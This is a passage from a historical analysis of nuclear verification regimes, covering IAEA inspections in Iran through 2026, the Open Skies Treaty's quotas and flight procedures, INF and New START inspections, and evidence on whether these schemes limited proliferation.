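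Iran followed the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 and stopped in February 2006, when the board reported it to the Security Council. The Council ordered it to suspend enrichment and imposed several rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010, with Russian and Chinese support. Iran kept enriching, and went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013, some of them in a plant inside a mountain at Fordow that it disclosed only in 2009. Sanctions damaged the economy and probably helped bring Iran to serious negotiations, but they did not stop the programme.

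### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms. It also removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

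Inspectors could follow uranium from the mines and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret plant was harder to supply. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again. If it refused access to a suspected site, it had 14 days to settle the matter with the IAEA. If that failed, a commission of the eight parties had a week to decide, by five votes if necessary, and Iran then had three more days to comply. The United States, the European Union and the three European governments could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China together. Critics complained that 24 days was too long. Supporters replied that traces of uranium are hard to remove, as Iran had found at Kalaye Electric.

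The parties also agreed a procedure, called "snapback", that prevented a Security Council veto from blocking the return of sanctions. The Council's resolution endorsing the agreement, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), ended the earlier sanctions and set its own provisions to expire after ten years. Before then, any party could complain of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wanted them back could veto that vote.

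The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. President Donald Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the IAEA's access to its centrifuge workshops. Two months later it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

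The inspections worked while the agreement lasted, but they could not protect it from a party dissatisfied with its terms. Iran's reward for compliance also depended on American policy.

### The finding and the attacks of June 2025

The dispute that led to Iran's second referral began with documents that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. The documents pointed to places where Iran appeared to have done secret nuclear work, mostly before 2004. While Iran still applied the Additional Protocol, the IAEA took samples at some of these places and found uranium particles. For years it asked Iran where the uranium had come from and where it was now, but it did not get answers it considered credible.

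On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants and other targets the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran accused the IAEA of helping its attackers. *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reports that Rafael Grossi, the director general, rejected this and said nobody could believe that a report would trigger military action. Israel had prepared the attack long before the vote, so Grossi was probably right that the report did not trigger it, but the finding helped Israel justify the timing. Grossi had also said that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb.

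Iran suspended cooperation in July. In September it agreed with Grossi in Cairo on new inspection procedures, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). They did not get into the bombed ones. When the board passed another critical resolution on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement finished. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections once more.

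Bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors had known best, and left inspectors with less information about the uranium, the centrifuges and any surviving equipment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Grossi's June report, lists 22 declared nuclear facilities, including an enrichment plant at Isfahan whose precise location the agency does not know. Iran had announced the plant shortly before the first attacks, and the attacks forced inspectors to cancel their visit. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but the IAEA could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. The agency believes that one site still holds more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board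 passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

A diplomatic solution briefly seemed possible in June 2026. On the 17th, Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final agreement. The memorandum said the uranium might be diluted in Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared it over on 8 July. These details come from Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a condensed Persian version of Grossi's November report.

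### The second referral and the current position

The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after its finding. Twenty-three countries voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China hold vetoes.

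Britain, France and Germany had already started the snapback procedure in August 2025, and the earlier sanctions came back into force on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. Russia and China say this was illegal, partly because the United States had abandoned the agreement and, in their view, the Europeans had broken it too. They have since blocked the committee that should oversee the sanctions. The committee had still not met a year after it was re-established, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China also vetoed an extension of the mandate of the committee's panel of experts.

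Snapback therefore solved only part of the problem Baruch had raised. It could restore sanctions over Russian and Chinese opposition, but it could not make those governments enforce the sanctions or help monitor them.

Grossi's report of 13 November 2026 repeated that the IAEA could not conclude that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use. This does not mean that Iran has diverted any. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility during the reporting period. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes Grossi urging Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), Iran had told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended.

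In Mehr News' *ايران* (2026), Iran argues that its safeguards agreement makes no provision for war and that the IAEA failed to condemn the attacks. The IAEA replies that a country cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances, and American diplomats add that inspectors have kept working in Ukraine throughout a worse war. The legal argument favours the IAEA, but the comparison with Ukraine leaves out Iran's main security problem, which is that a full inventory would show which uranium and centrifuges had survived and where they were. If it leaked, the United States or Israel could use it to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security. It gives Iran a reason to refuse an inventory even if it has no plan to build a bomb, although a government with such a plan would refuse too.

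Iran could still leave the NPT. Supporters of a withdrawal bill say the treaty has not protected the country from attack, though one insisted that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons was unchanged (Tehran Times, *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). On 23 November 2026 the chairman of parliament's national security committee said members were ready to pass such a bill urgently if the country's leaders decided to leave (Vesti.bg, *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО*, 2026). After the three months' notice expired, the IAEA would lose its legal right under the current agreement to look for the missing uranium.

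## Opening territory to observation flights

Eisenhower proposed Open Skies in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused. The Treaty on Open Skies later revived the idea, and 34 countries opened their territory to each other's observation flights. Unlike IAEA inspections, which depend on a promise about nuclear material, Open Skies did not require countries to promise to limit their weapons.

### Eisenhower's offer at Geneva

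On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. He wanted to guard "against the possibility of a great surprise attack", as quoted in *20 years of Open Skies* from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE hosts the commission that runs the present treaty.

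The idea came from a panel of experts that Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's advisers, had gathered at the Quantico marine base in Virginia the month before. Harold Stassen, the president's adviser on disarmament, also supported it. Eisenhower's advisers feared a surprise nuclear attack and knew very little about Soviet forces. They wanted an answer to a Soviet disarmament plan of May 1955, which had offered inspectors at ports, railway junctions and airfields. The American proposal promised some benefit even if the Soviets refused, because a refusal would make Moscow look secretive.

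Eisenhower's proposal brought him some of the highest approval ratings of his presidency, according to *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019), an article defending the later treaty. It was popular at home even though it invited Soviet aircraft into American airspace soon after the worst of the anti-communist scare.

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, responded politely at the conference table. But Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told Eisenhower after the session that the plan was just a way of spying on the Soviet Union, according to Eisenhower's memoirs. Bulganin gave a fuller answer in August, saying that both countries were so large that they could hide whatever they liked from aircraft, and that the plan left out forces stationed in other countries. *Open Skies*, a history of the idea by Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004), reports these remarks.

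Bulganin's first point is hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's, since flights that could find nothing would have been useless for spying. His second point was fair, because many American bombers operated from bases abroad, which Soviet aircraft would not have been allowed to photograph. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) reports that the Soviet government also believed the United States had more to gain. That belief was almost certainly correct. Anyone could buy maps of the United States and read about its bases in the newspapers. Photographs of Soviet airfields would have given the Americans a list of targets and shown them that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than they feared.

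### Observation without consent

Eisenhower already had another way to get the photographs. In November 1954, eight months before the summit, he had approved the U-2, a spy plane that could fly at an altitude of about 21 kilometres, higher than Soviet fighters could reach. The CIA began flying it over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Soviet radar tracked the flights, and the Soviet government protested in private because a public protest would have revealed that it couldn't stop them.

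The CIA made about two dozen of these flights. The first ones photographed so few aircraft at bomber bases that American fears of a "bomber gap" faded. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. The American government claimed it had lost a weather plane, and Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot, Francis Gary Powers. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. Dunay and colleagues write that the incident made the Soviet Union even more hostile to Open Skies.

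That August the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite. The mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, American analysts had used further satellite photographs to cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, which also discredited the supposed "missile gap". The Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites from 1962 and gradually stopped objecting to American ones. In 1972 the two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which mainly meant satellites.

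Satellites gave both superpowers much of the reassurance that Eisenhower had wanted from Open Skies. The American photographs showed that the Soviet Union was less well armed than many Americans had believed, and arguably made the arms race less dangerous. But each government kept its pictures secret and decided what to tell its allies, so the smaller countries of Europe, which would have been the battlefield in a war, could not check what they were told.

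### What had changed by 1989

Soviet policy did not change for most of the next two decades. At a conference in Stockholm on military exercises in Europe, which began in 1984, a Soviet delegate still dismissed inspection as "a legalized means of collecting intelligence data". Twenty days before the conference ended in September 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, arrived and announced that the Soviet Union would accept inspection from the ground and the air. Dunay and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West, had won an argument within the Soviet leadership. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further and brought American inspectors to Soviet missile bases.

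On 12 May 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in a speech at Texas A&M University. He wanted to test whether Gorbachev's talk of openness was sincere. His advisers had first considered an American-Soviet arrangement, but the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, urged him to include the allies on both sides. Bush did so without warning the other NATO governments, and they responded coolly.

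American officials now had to consider what Soviet cameras might record in the United States. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies judged that they could tolerate about one overflight a week, with enough notice. In 1955, by contrast, Eisenhower had been fairly sure that the United States had little to lose by making his offer. In January 1990 a Canadian transport aircraft made a trial flight over Hungary, which was still a member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

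Negotiations opened in Ottawa in February 1990 and soon stalled. The Soviet Union wanted flights to use the host country's aircraft, because a visitor's plane might carry hidden equipment, and it wanted weaker sensors than NATO did. It also revived a version of Bulganin's earlier complaint by asking for the right to fly over American bases in countries such as the Philippines, but eventually dropped this demand.

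Hungary and Romania signed their own agreement in May 1991, without waiting for a wider treaty, while they were quarrelling over the treatment of the Hungarian minority in Transylvania. It allowed each country up to four flights a year over the other, and it showed that neighbours on poor terms could make observation flights work with ordinary aircraft and cameras.

Two later developments saved the wider talks. Before signing a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet Union had moved about 57,300 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, where that treaty's inspectors could not go. This gave NATO and the eastern European governments a stronger reason to want Open Skies, which would cover the whole country. Then the failed coup of August 1991 weakened the Soviet officials who had resisted Open Skies.

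Governments signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It did not enter into force until 1 January 2002 because Russia, Belarus and Ukraine were slow to ratify it. In the meantime the signatories carried out nearly 400 test flights, so the crews had a decade of practice before the first official flight.

### Quotas and sensor limits

Each member had to accept a certain number of flights every year, its passive quota. Its active quota, the number of flights it could make over other members, could not exceed its passive quota. A flight's maximum distance depended on the airfield where it began. The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) gives the treaty's original figures, some of which appear below.

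| Country or group | Flights it had to accept each year | Maximum distance per flight |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 3,000 to 4,900 km |
| Russia and Belarus together | 42 | 5,000 to 6,500 km |
| Canada | 12 | 5,000 to 6,000 km |
| Ukraine | 12 | 2,100 km |
| Germany | 12 | 1,200 km |
| Poland | 6 | 1,400 km |
| Portugal | 2 | 1,030 to 1,700 km |

No country could use more than half of another's quota, which prevented the United States from taking most of the flights over Russia. In the first distribution, which covered only part of the quotas, other countries received 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, including eight for the United States. Russia and Belarus received the only four flights over the United States, and no other country had requested any.

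Negotiators limited the sensors by ground resolution, the smallest distance between two objects at which an image still shows them as separate.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic cameras | 30 cm | Recognising types of vehicle and installation |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | The same, with a live picture on board |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | Seeing heat, by day or night |
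| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m | Finding large objects, such as ships and buildings, through cloud |

At a resolution of 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a lorry but cannot study the tank's design. The negotiators chose this limit to keep inspection from revealing too much. A government could see whether an army was gathering near its border without learning much about how to defeat it. The sensors also had to be commercially available to every member, so no country could use secret equipment.

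### One flight from notice to photograph

If Canada had wanted to photograph military bases in western Russia in 2010, it would first have secured a flight at the quota talks in autumn 2009.

Canada had to notify Russia and every other member at least 72 hours before arriving. The notice included the crew's names and passport numbers and the flight's approximate length, but not its route. Russia had 24 hours to reply, and could insist that the Canadians use a Russian aircraft. This right, nicknamed the "taxi option", settled the dispute over hidden equipment.

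If the Canadians brought their own plane, its sensors had to stay covered until the observation flight. The covers opened only from the outside, so nobody could take pictures on the way in. Russian officials checked the covers on arrival and then inspected the aircraft and its sensors. Either side could also ask for a pass over a calibration target, a marked pattern on the ground that shows how sharp the images are.

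After reaching the airfield where the flight would start, the Canadians submitted their route. Take-off had to be at least 24 hours later. Russia had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It could propose them because of bad weather, problems at an airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, but it could not put any place off limits, even a military base in restricted airspace. If the two sides could not agree within eight hours, Canada could cancel without using any of its quota.

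The camera partly determined the height. Resolution becomes coarser in proportion to the distance from the ground. If a camera resolves 15 centimetres at 1,000 metres, its resolution at height *H*, in metres, is:

resolution = 15 cm × *H* / 1,000

The aircraft had to fly at 2,000 metres or higher to keep the camera's resolution no finer than 30 centimetres. The camera would have resolved 22.5 centimetres at 1,500 metres, which was finer than allowed, and 45 centimetres at 3,000 metres, which was legal but less useful.

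If the cloud base was at 1,500 metres, the crew could not use this camera from below the cloud, but they could have used a less powerful one that resolved 30 centimetres at 1,000 metres. The American aircraft, converted Boeing airliners called OC-135Bs, carried one set of cameras for flying at about 900 metres and another for flying above 10,000 metres.

Two Russian monitors and an interpreter normally flew with the Canadians, along with one more monitor for each sensor control station. They could check that the crew followed the agreed route. The aircraft could not transmit its images or collect radio signals. Afterwards both sides watched the film go into sealed containers, and officials from one country could observe while the other developed it. Russia received a copy, and every other member could buy one. The visit could last no more than 96 hours from arrival to the end of the flight.

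A Russian commander therefore had at least four days' warning that an aircraft would take pictures, and at least one day's warning of where. This was enough time to move a few vehicles into a shed or postpone an exercise. Hiding an army preparing to invade was much harder, and that was the threat the flights were meant to reveal.

### What the flights achieved

Russia made the first official flight in August 2002. Members had completed 500 flights by August 2008, 1,000 by August 2013 and 1,500 by October 2019. Bell and Wier count more than 500 American and allied flights over Russia in the first 16 years. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States.

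Most of these flights were routine, and nobody can say how many misunderstandings they prevented. The best test came in Ukraine in early 2014, as Russia seized Crimea and massed troops near the border. Members used flights over Ukraine and Russia to photograph Russian forces. Some flights took place at Ukraine's invitation, outside the normal quotas. According to Bell and Wier, European governments could share the pictures at once, without declassifying anything, because every member had a right to them.

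A government could also obstruct flights when they were most needed. In April 2014, Russia cancelled an American flight over Russian territory, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*. Other flights helped governments agree on what was happening, but Russia kept Crimea and went on to support a war in eastern Ukraine.

The United States flew over Ukraine again on 6 December 2018, after Russian forces had fired on and captured three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Sea of Azov. Bell and Wier praise the "shareable, incontrovertible imagery" from this flight. But its political value was probably greater than the value of its images. NTI notes that the aircraft probably did not go close to the contested areas, and the American government openly described the flight as a demonstration of support for Ukraine.

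### Kaliningrad, Georgia and other disputes

Flights could not come within ten kilometres of the border of a country outside the treaty. In 2008 Russia fought a war with Georgia and recognised two breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* explains that Russia therefore refused, from 2010, to allow flights close to its border with the two regions. Most countries regard both regions as part of Georgia, a treaty member, so in those countries' view the rule did not apply. Georgia responded in 2012 by refusing to accept Russian flights.

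Russia used a different argument in Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 a Polish aircraft flew a zigzag over it and, according to Russia, endangered civil aviation. Russia then limited flights there to 500 kilometres, a limit with no basis in the treaty. Kaliningrad is about 200 kilometres across, so a crew could still cross it twice, but some of the area was left uncovered. Russia relaxed the limit slightly in February 2020, when it let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres.

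Other members also restricted flights. Turkey kept a Russian aircraft away from its border with Syria in 2016. In 2017 the United States shortened Russian flights over Hawaii, the home of its Pacific Fleet, and Russia retaliated by closing some airfields to American crews. In 2018 no regular flights took place because the Georgian dispute had prevented agreement on quotas. The commission in Vienna decides by consensus, so two members could halt flights for all 34.

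These were real breaches, but most of Russia remained open. Davis reports that even the US State Department acknowledged in its annual compliance reports that some rules were ambiguous. The department did not formally declare Russia in violation until 2018, under Trump.

### The American and Russian withdrawals

On 21 May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would leave, citing the Russian restrictions. It also accused Russia of using the flights to photograph American and European infrastructure for targeting. Any member could leave with six months' notice, and the American withdrawal took effect on 22 November. Ten NATO members and two partner countries publicly regretted the decision, although they shared some of the American concerns about Russia.

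The United States also had practical reasons for impatience. Its two OC-135Bs dated from the 1960s. A fire broke out in the cabin on one mission in 2016, and in 2017 the United States failed to complete about a third of its planned missions over Russia. Replacing the aircraft would have been expensive, and the country already had excellent satellites.

Russia now faced a version of the problem that Bulganin had described. It could no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass on the pictures. In November 2020 it asked the other members for written guarantees that they would not give the data to the United States. It also wanted them to promise access to all their territory, including American bases. On 22 December it demanded an answer by 1 January. Sixteen European members rejected the deadline but offered to keep talking, according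 to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

The demand about data was understandable, since the treaty gave only members a right to the images. But compliance would have been almost impossible to check, because NATO governments share intelligence constantly. Russia also spent very little time looking for a solution.

Joe Biden had criticised the American withdrawal during his campaign, but as president he could not easily reverse it, because rejoining would probably have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. On 27 May 2021 his administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin. Russia gave formal notice in June and left on 18 December 2021, about two months before it invaded Ukraine.

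Thirty-two countries remain in the treaty in 2026, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, and they still have a commission in Vienna. They have little left to observe, because almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not normally fly over each other. Graef expected the remaining members to turn to Belarus, Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. But Belarus had shared Russia's aircraft and quota and took no part in flights in 2022, and the war has closed Ukraine's airspace. There is little public information about flights in 2026.

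The members have kept some of the equipment and skills. Germany bought an Airbus for observation flights and in July 2021 used it to photograph the floods in the west of the country, which was useful but did not provide military reassurance.

### Whether satellites made the flights redundant

Even in 1992, most analysts thought the United States would learn little from the treaty that it could not learn from its own satellites. The main argument for the flights was their value to the other members. Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt, two researchers in Hamburg quoted by The Moscow Times (2021), pointed out that most of America's European allies had no reconnaissance satellites.

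Commercial satellites have weakened that argument. In 2004 the best of them resolved about 60 centimetres, so aircraft had a clear advantage. By 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), companies were selling images at 25 centimetres. This is slightly sharper than the treaty allowed, so even a small country can now buy better images than it could have taken on a treaty flight.

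A country that buys satellite images from companies still depends on the governments those companies answer to. For several days in March 2025, while Ukraine was at war, the United States suspended the country's access to a service that supplied commercial satellite images. Under the Open Skies treaty, Portugal had the same right as the United States to the pictures taken on observation flights, and no other member could legally withdraw that right.

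Bell and Wier also argue that aircraft were harder to evade. A country can predict a satellite's pass several days ahead, they write, but it got only 24 hours' notice of a flight. This overstates the aircraft's advantage, because the host knew several days ahead that an aircraft was coming, even if it did not know the route. Commercial companies also have many more satellites than they did in 2019, so there are fewer gaps between passes. Aircraft could still fly beneath high cloud and choose a better angle.

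Infrared scanners might have given the flights a more lasting advantage. Dunay and colleagues noted in 2004 that no satellite could match the scanners' 50-centimetre resolution, and that heat can show whether a vehicle has been running or a factory is working. But members were still using only photographic and video cameras in 2021. Congress had passed restrictions in 2018 that virtually obliged the United States to oppose new infrared and radar sensors.

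The best remaining argument for the flights is that they produced shared images. After the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, many governments were wary of secret American evidence. Russian officials could not plausibly call an Open Skies photograph a forgery, because they had been on the aircraft, had watched the film being sealed and had their own copy.

But authenticity was seldom the main issue. In late 2021 and early 2022, newspapers around the world published commercial satellite images of Russian forces gathering near Ukraine. Russia did not deny that the troops were there, but said they were on exercises and that it had no plans to attack. Open Skies photographs would have shown the same forces, but not what Putin intended to do with them. Eisenhower had hoped that making surprise impossible would discourage an attack, but Russia invaded even though much of the world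 had watched it prepare.

By 2020 the flights were nearly redundant as a source of intelligence for the United States. They were still valuable to its smaller allies, which got equal access to evidence and regular contact with Russian officers. Because the flights cost so little compared with either country's military budget, the American government probably lost more in goodwill among its allies by withdrawing than it saved in money.

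### Inspectors at missile bases

Photographs from above cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. For that, the United States and Russia relied on inspectors.

The ban in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF) covered ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From July 1988, inspectors counted the missiles at declared bases, watched both sides destroy them, and returned at short notice to check that no new ones had appeared. Each country also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

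The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty specified, but the ban continued. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it no longer had the right to send inspectors, and the two governments had no other agreed way to investigate. Inspectors might not have found a missile that Russia was determined to hide. Russia denied the charge, and the two governments argued for years over evidence that the United States was reluctant to publish. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

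New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice before arriving in the country and only then named the base. Their hosts told them how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose section with the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

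The inspectors could not count every warhead this way, but a government that lied about many of its missiles would have seriously risked exposure. The two countries carried out 328 inspections under New START. Inspections were suspended by both countries in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from making equivalent visits.

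In February 2023 Putin suspended Russian participation in New START, complaining that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them. His concern had some basis, since Ukrainian drones had struck a bomber base at Engels in December 2022, but raising it was also a convenient way to put pressure on Ukraine's supporters. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limit on warheads. Without inspections, the United States became less confident that it could confirm this.

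In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections, and there was no formal agreement on it when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Neither country now has a treaty right to inspect the other's missile and bomber bases. Each can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but estimates of how many warheads the missiles carry are becoming less certain each year.

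## Measuring whether the schemes limited the spread of weapons

Whether the schemes worked depends on which goal they are judged by. Non-proliferation officials look at how many countries have the bomb. Bohr and the drafters of the NPT also wanted governments to reduce or give up the arsenals they already had. IAEA inspectors try to warn other governments early enough for them to act, and Eisenhower offered Open Skies to reduce the fear of surprise attack. The record is good on the number of nuclear-armed countries, mixed on arsenals and warning, and poor at present on fear of attack. It is much harder to say how much the schemes contributed to these results.

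### Kennedy's forecast and the countries that could have built a bomb

In March 1963 there were four nuclear powers. Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. By 1975 there were seven at most, counting Israel and India. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa is the only other country to have built any.

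The comparison somewhat overstates the schemes' success. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he was warning that the weapons might spread this way "unless we are successful". Three months later, American intelligence agencies gave a more cautious forecast in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). They named eight countries, besides France and the three older nuclear powers, that could develop usable nuclear weapons within ten years. They thought only China had started a weapons programme, and that Israel would probably try to build a weapon unless outsiders stopped it.

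| Country | Estimated time from decision to first test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1 to 2 years | Built no bomb; ratified the NPT in 1969 |
| Israel | 2 to 3 years | Probably had a bomb by 1967; never joined the NPT |
| Sweden | 2 to 3 years | Considered a bomb and dropped the idea; ratified in 1970 |
| West Germany | 4 to 5 years | Built no bomb; ratified in 1975 |
| India | 4 to 5 years | Exploded a device in 1974; never joined the NPT |
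| Italy | 5 to 6 years | Built no bomb; ratified in 1975 |
| Japan | 5 to 6 years | Built no bomb; ratified in 1976 |
| China | Already under way, with a test possible in 1964 | Tested in October 1964; joined the NPT in 1992 |

Three of the eight countries on the list built weapons. Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, which were not on it, later did too. Technical ability was therefore a poor guide to which countries would build them.

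The dates also limit how much credit the NPT deserves. If the five countries that abstained had decided to build nuclear weapons in 1963 or 1964, all of them could have tested a device by about 1970, when the treaty came into force. West Germany, Italy and Japan did not ratify it for another five or six years. The treaty may have helped keep these countries from changing their minds, but it can't explain why they held back in the 1960s.

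### Warheads since 1986

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of 83 per cent, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count by the Federation of American Scientists (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the fall happened in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, although officials often credit current or recent arms control agreements. The present total is still a failure by the standard of 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted zero.

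The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, which hides a recent increase in the number that armed forces could use. SIPRI (2026) estimates that usable warheads rose from 9,614 to 9,745 in a year. Russia accounts for 91 of the extra 131, China for 20, and India and North Korea for ten each. SIPRI revises its estimates as information improves, so some of these warheads may not be new. But the number of usable warheads has risen for nine years in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

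The overall total may soon rise as well. The United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads more slowly, while governments are deploying new ones faster, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The NPT's members could not agree on a final document at their May 2026 review conference, the third such failure in a row.

### Warning and fear of attack

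Warning is useful only if it arrives while other governments can still act. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, describes several cases where it came late. In the late 1950s, Israel began work on a secret reactor and reprocessing plant with French help. American intelligence did not learn of the weapons programme until a few years later, and tended to underestimate its progress through the 1960s.

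North Korea began building its reactor at Yongbyon in 1980. American analysts spotted it in 1982, realised in 1984 that its size made it well suited to making plutonium, and were convinced only in 1989 that the country wanted a bomb. By the time the United States had organised international action in 1992, North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme in Iraq. It thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to get a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq chose enrichment instead, and that work largely escaped notice.

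Inspectors did not give the first warning in any of these cases, but they were more useful once they had access, as their samples showed in North Korea in 1992 and Iran in 2003. Intelligence agencies sometimes did better on their own. In 1963 American analysts correctly predicted that China's first test would probably come in late 1964 or later, although they expected a plutonium bomb and China used enriched uranium.

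Researchers can't measure fear of surprise attack directly, but they can observe some of its causes. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American, and SIPRI thinks the risk of miscalculation is rising. Governments are also publishing less about their forces. Britain stopped giving figures for its operational warheads in 2021, the United States and Russia stopped exchanging data under New START in 2023, and France said in early 2026 that it would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal. Open Skies flights and missile-base inspections may have calmed both sides, but any such benefit depended on their continuing.

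### Whether nuclear help spreads the bomb

Political scientists have tried to separate the effects of these schemes from other influences. They usually compare "country-years", such as Brazil in 1975, and record for each whether the country had received nuclear help or joined a treaty, and whether it was seeking a bomb. They then check whether help or treaty membership is associated with seeking a bomb, after allowing for differences such as wealth and military rivalry.

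Matthew Fuhrmann, an American political scientist, assembled data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) used the data to study why suppliers offer help. A companion article, *Spreading Temptation* (2009), concluded that civilian help made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann argued that no assistance was "proliferation-proof."

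Other researchers studied narrower kinds of help. Matthew Kroenig examined "sensitive" assistance, meaning enrichment or reprocessing technology or bomb designs, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's own technical aid. According to Miller's summary, countries that had received sensitive assistance, or IAEA aid related to the fuel cycle, were more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Brown and Kaplow's result is awkward for the IAEA, which is supposed to both promote nuclear energy and prevent its misuse, but it does not show that the aid caused any country to want a bomb.

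Miller asked whether nuclear power programmes themselves lead to weapons. His main data cover 1954 to 2000, and he left out research reactors.

| Country's situation | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
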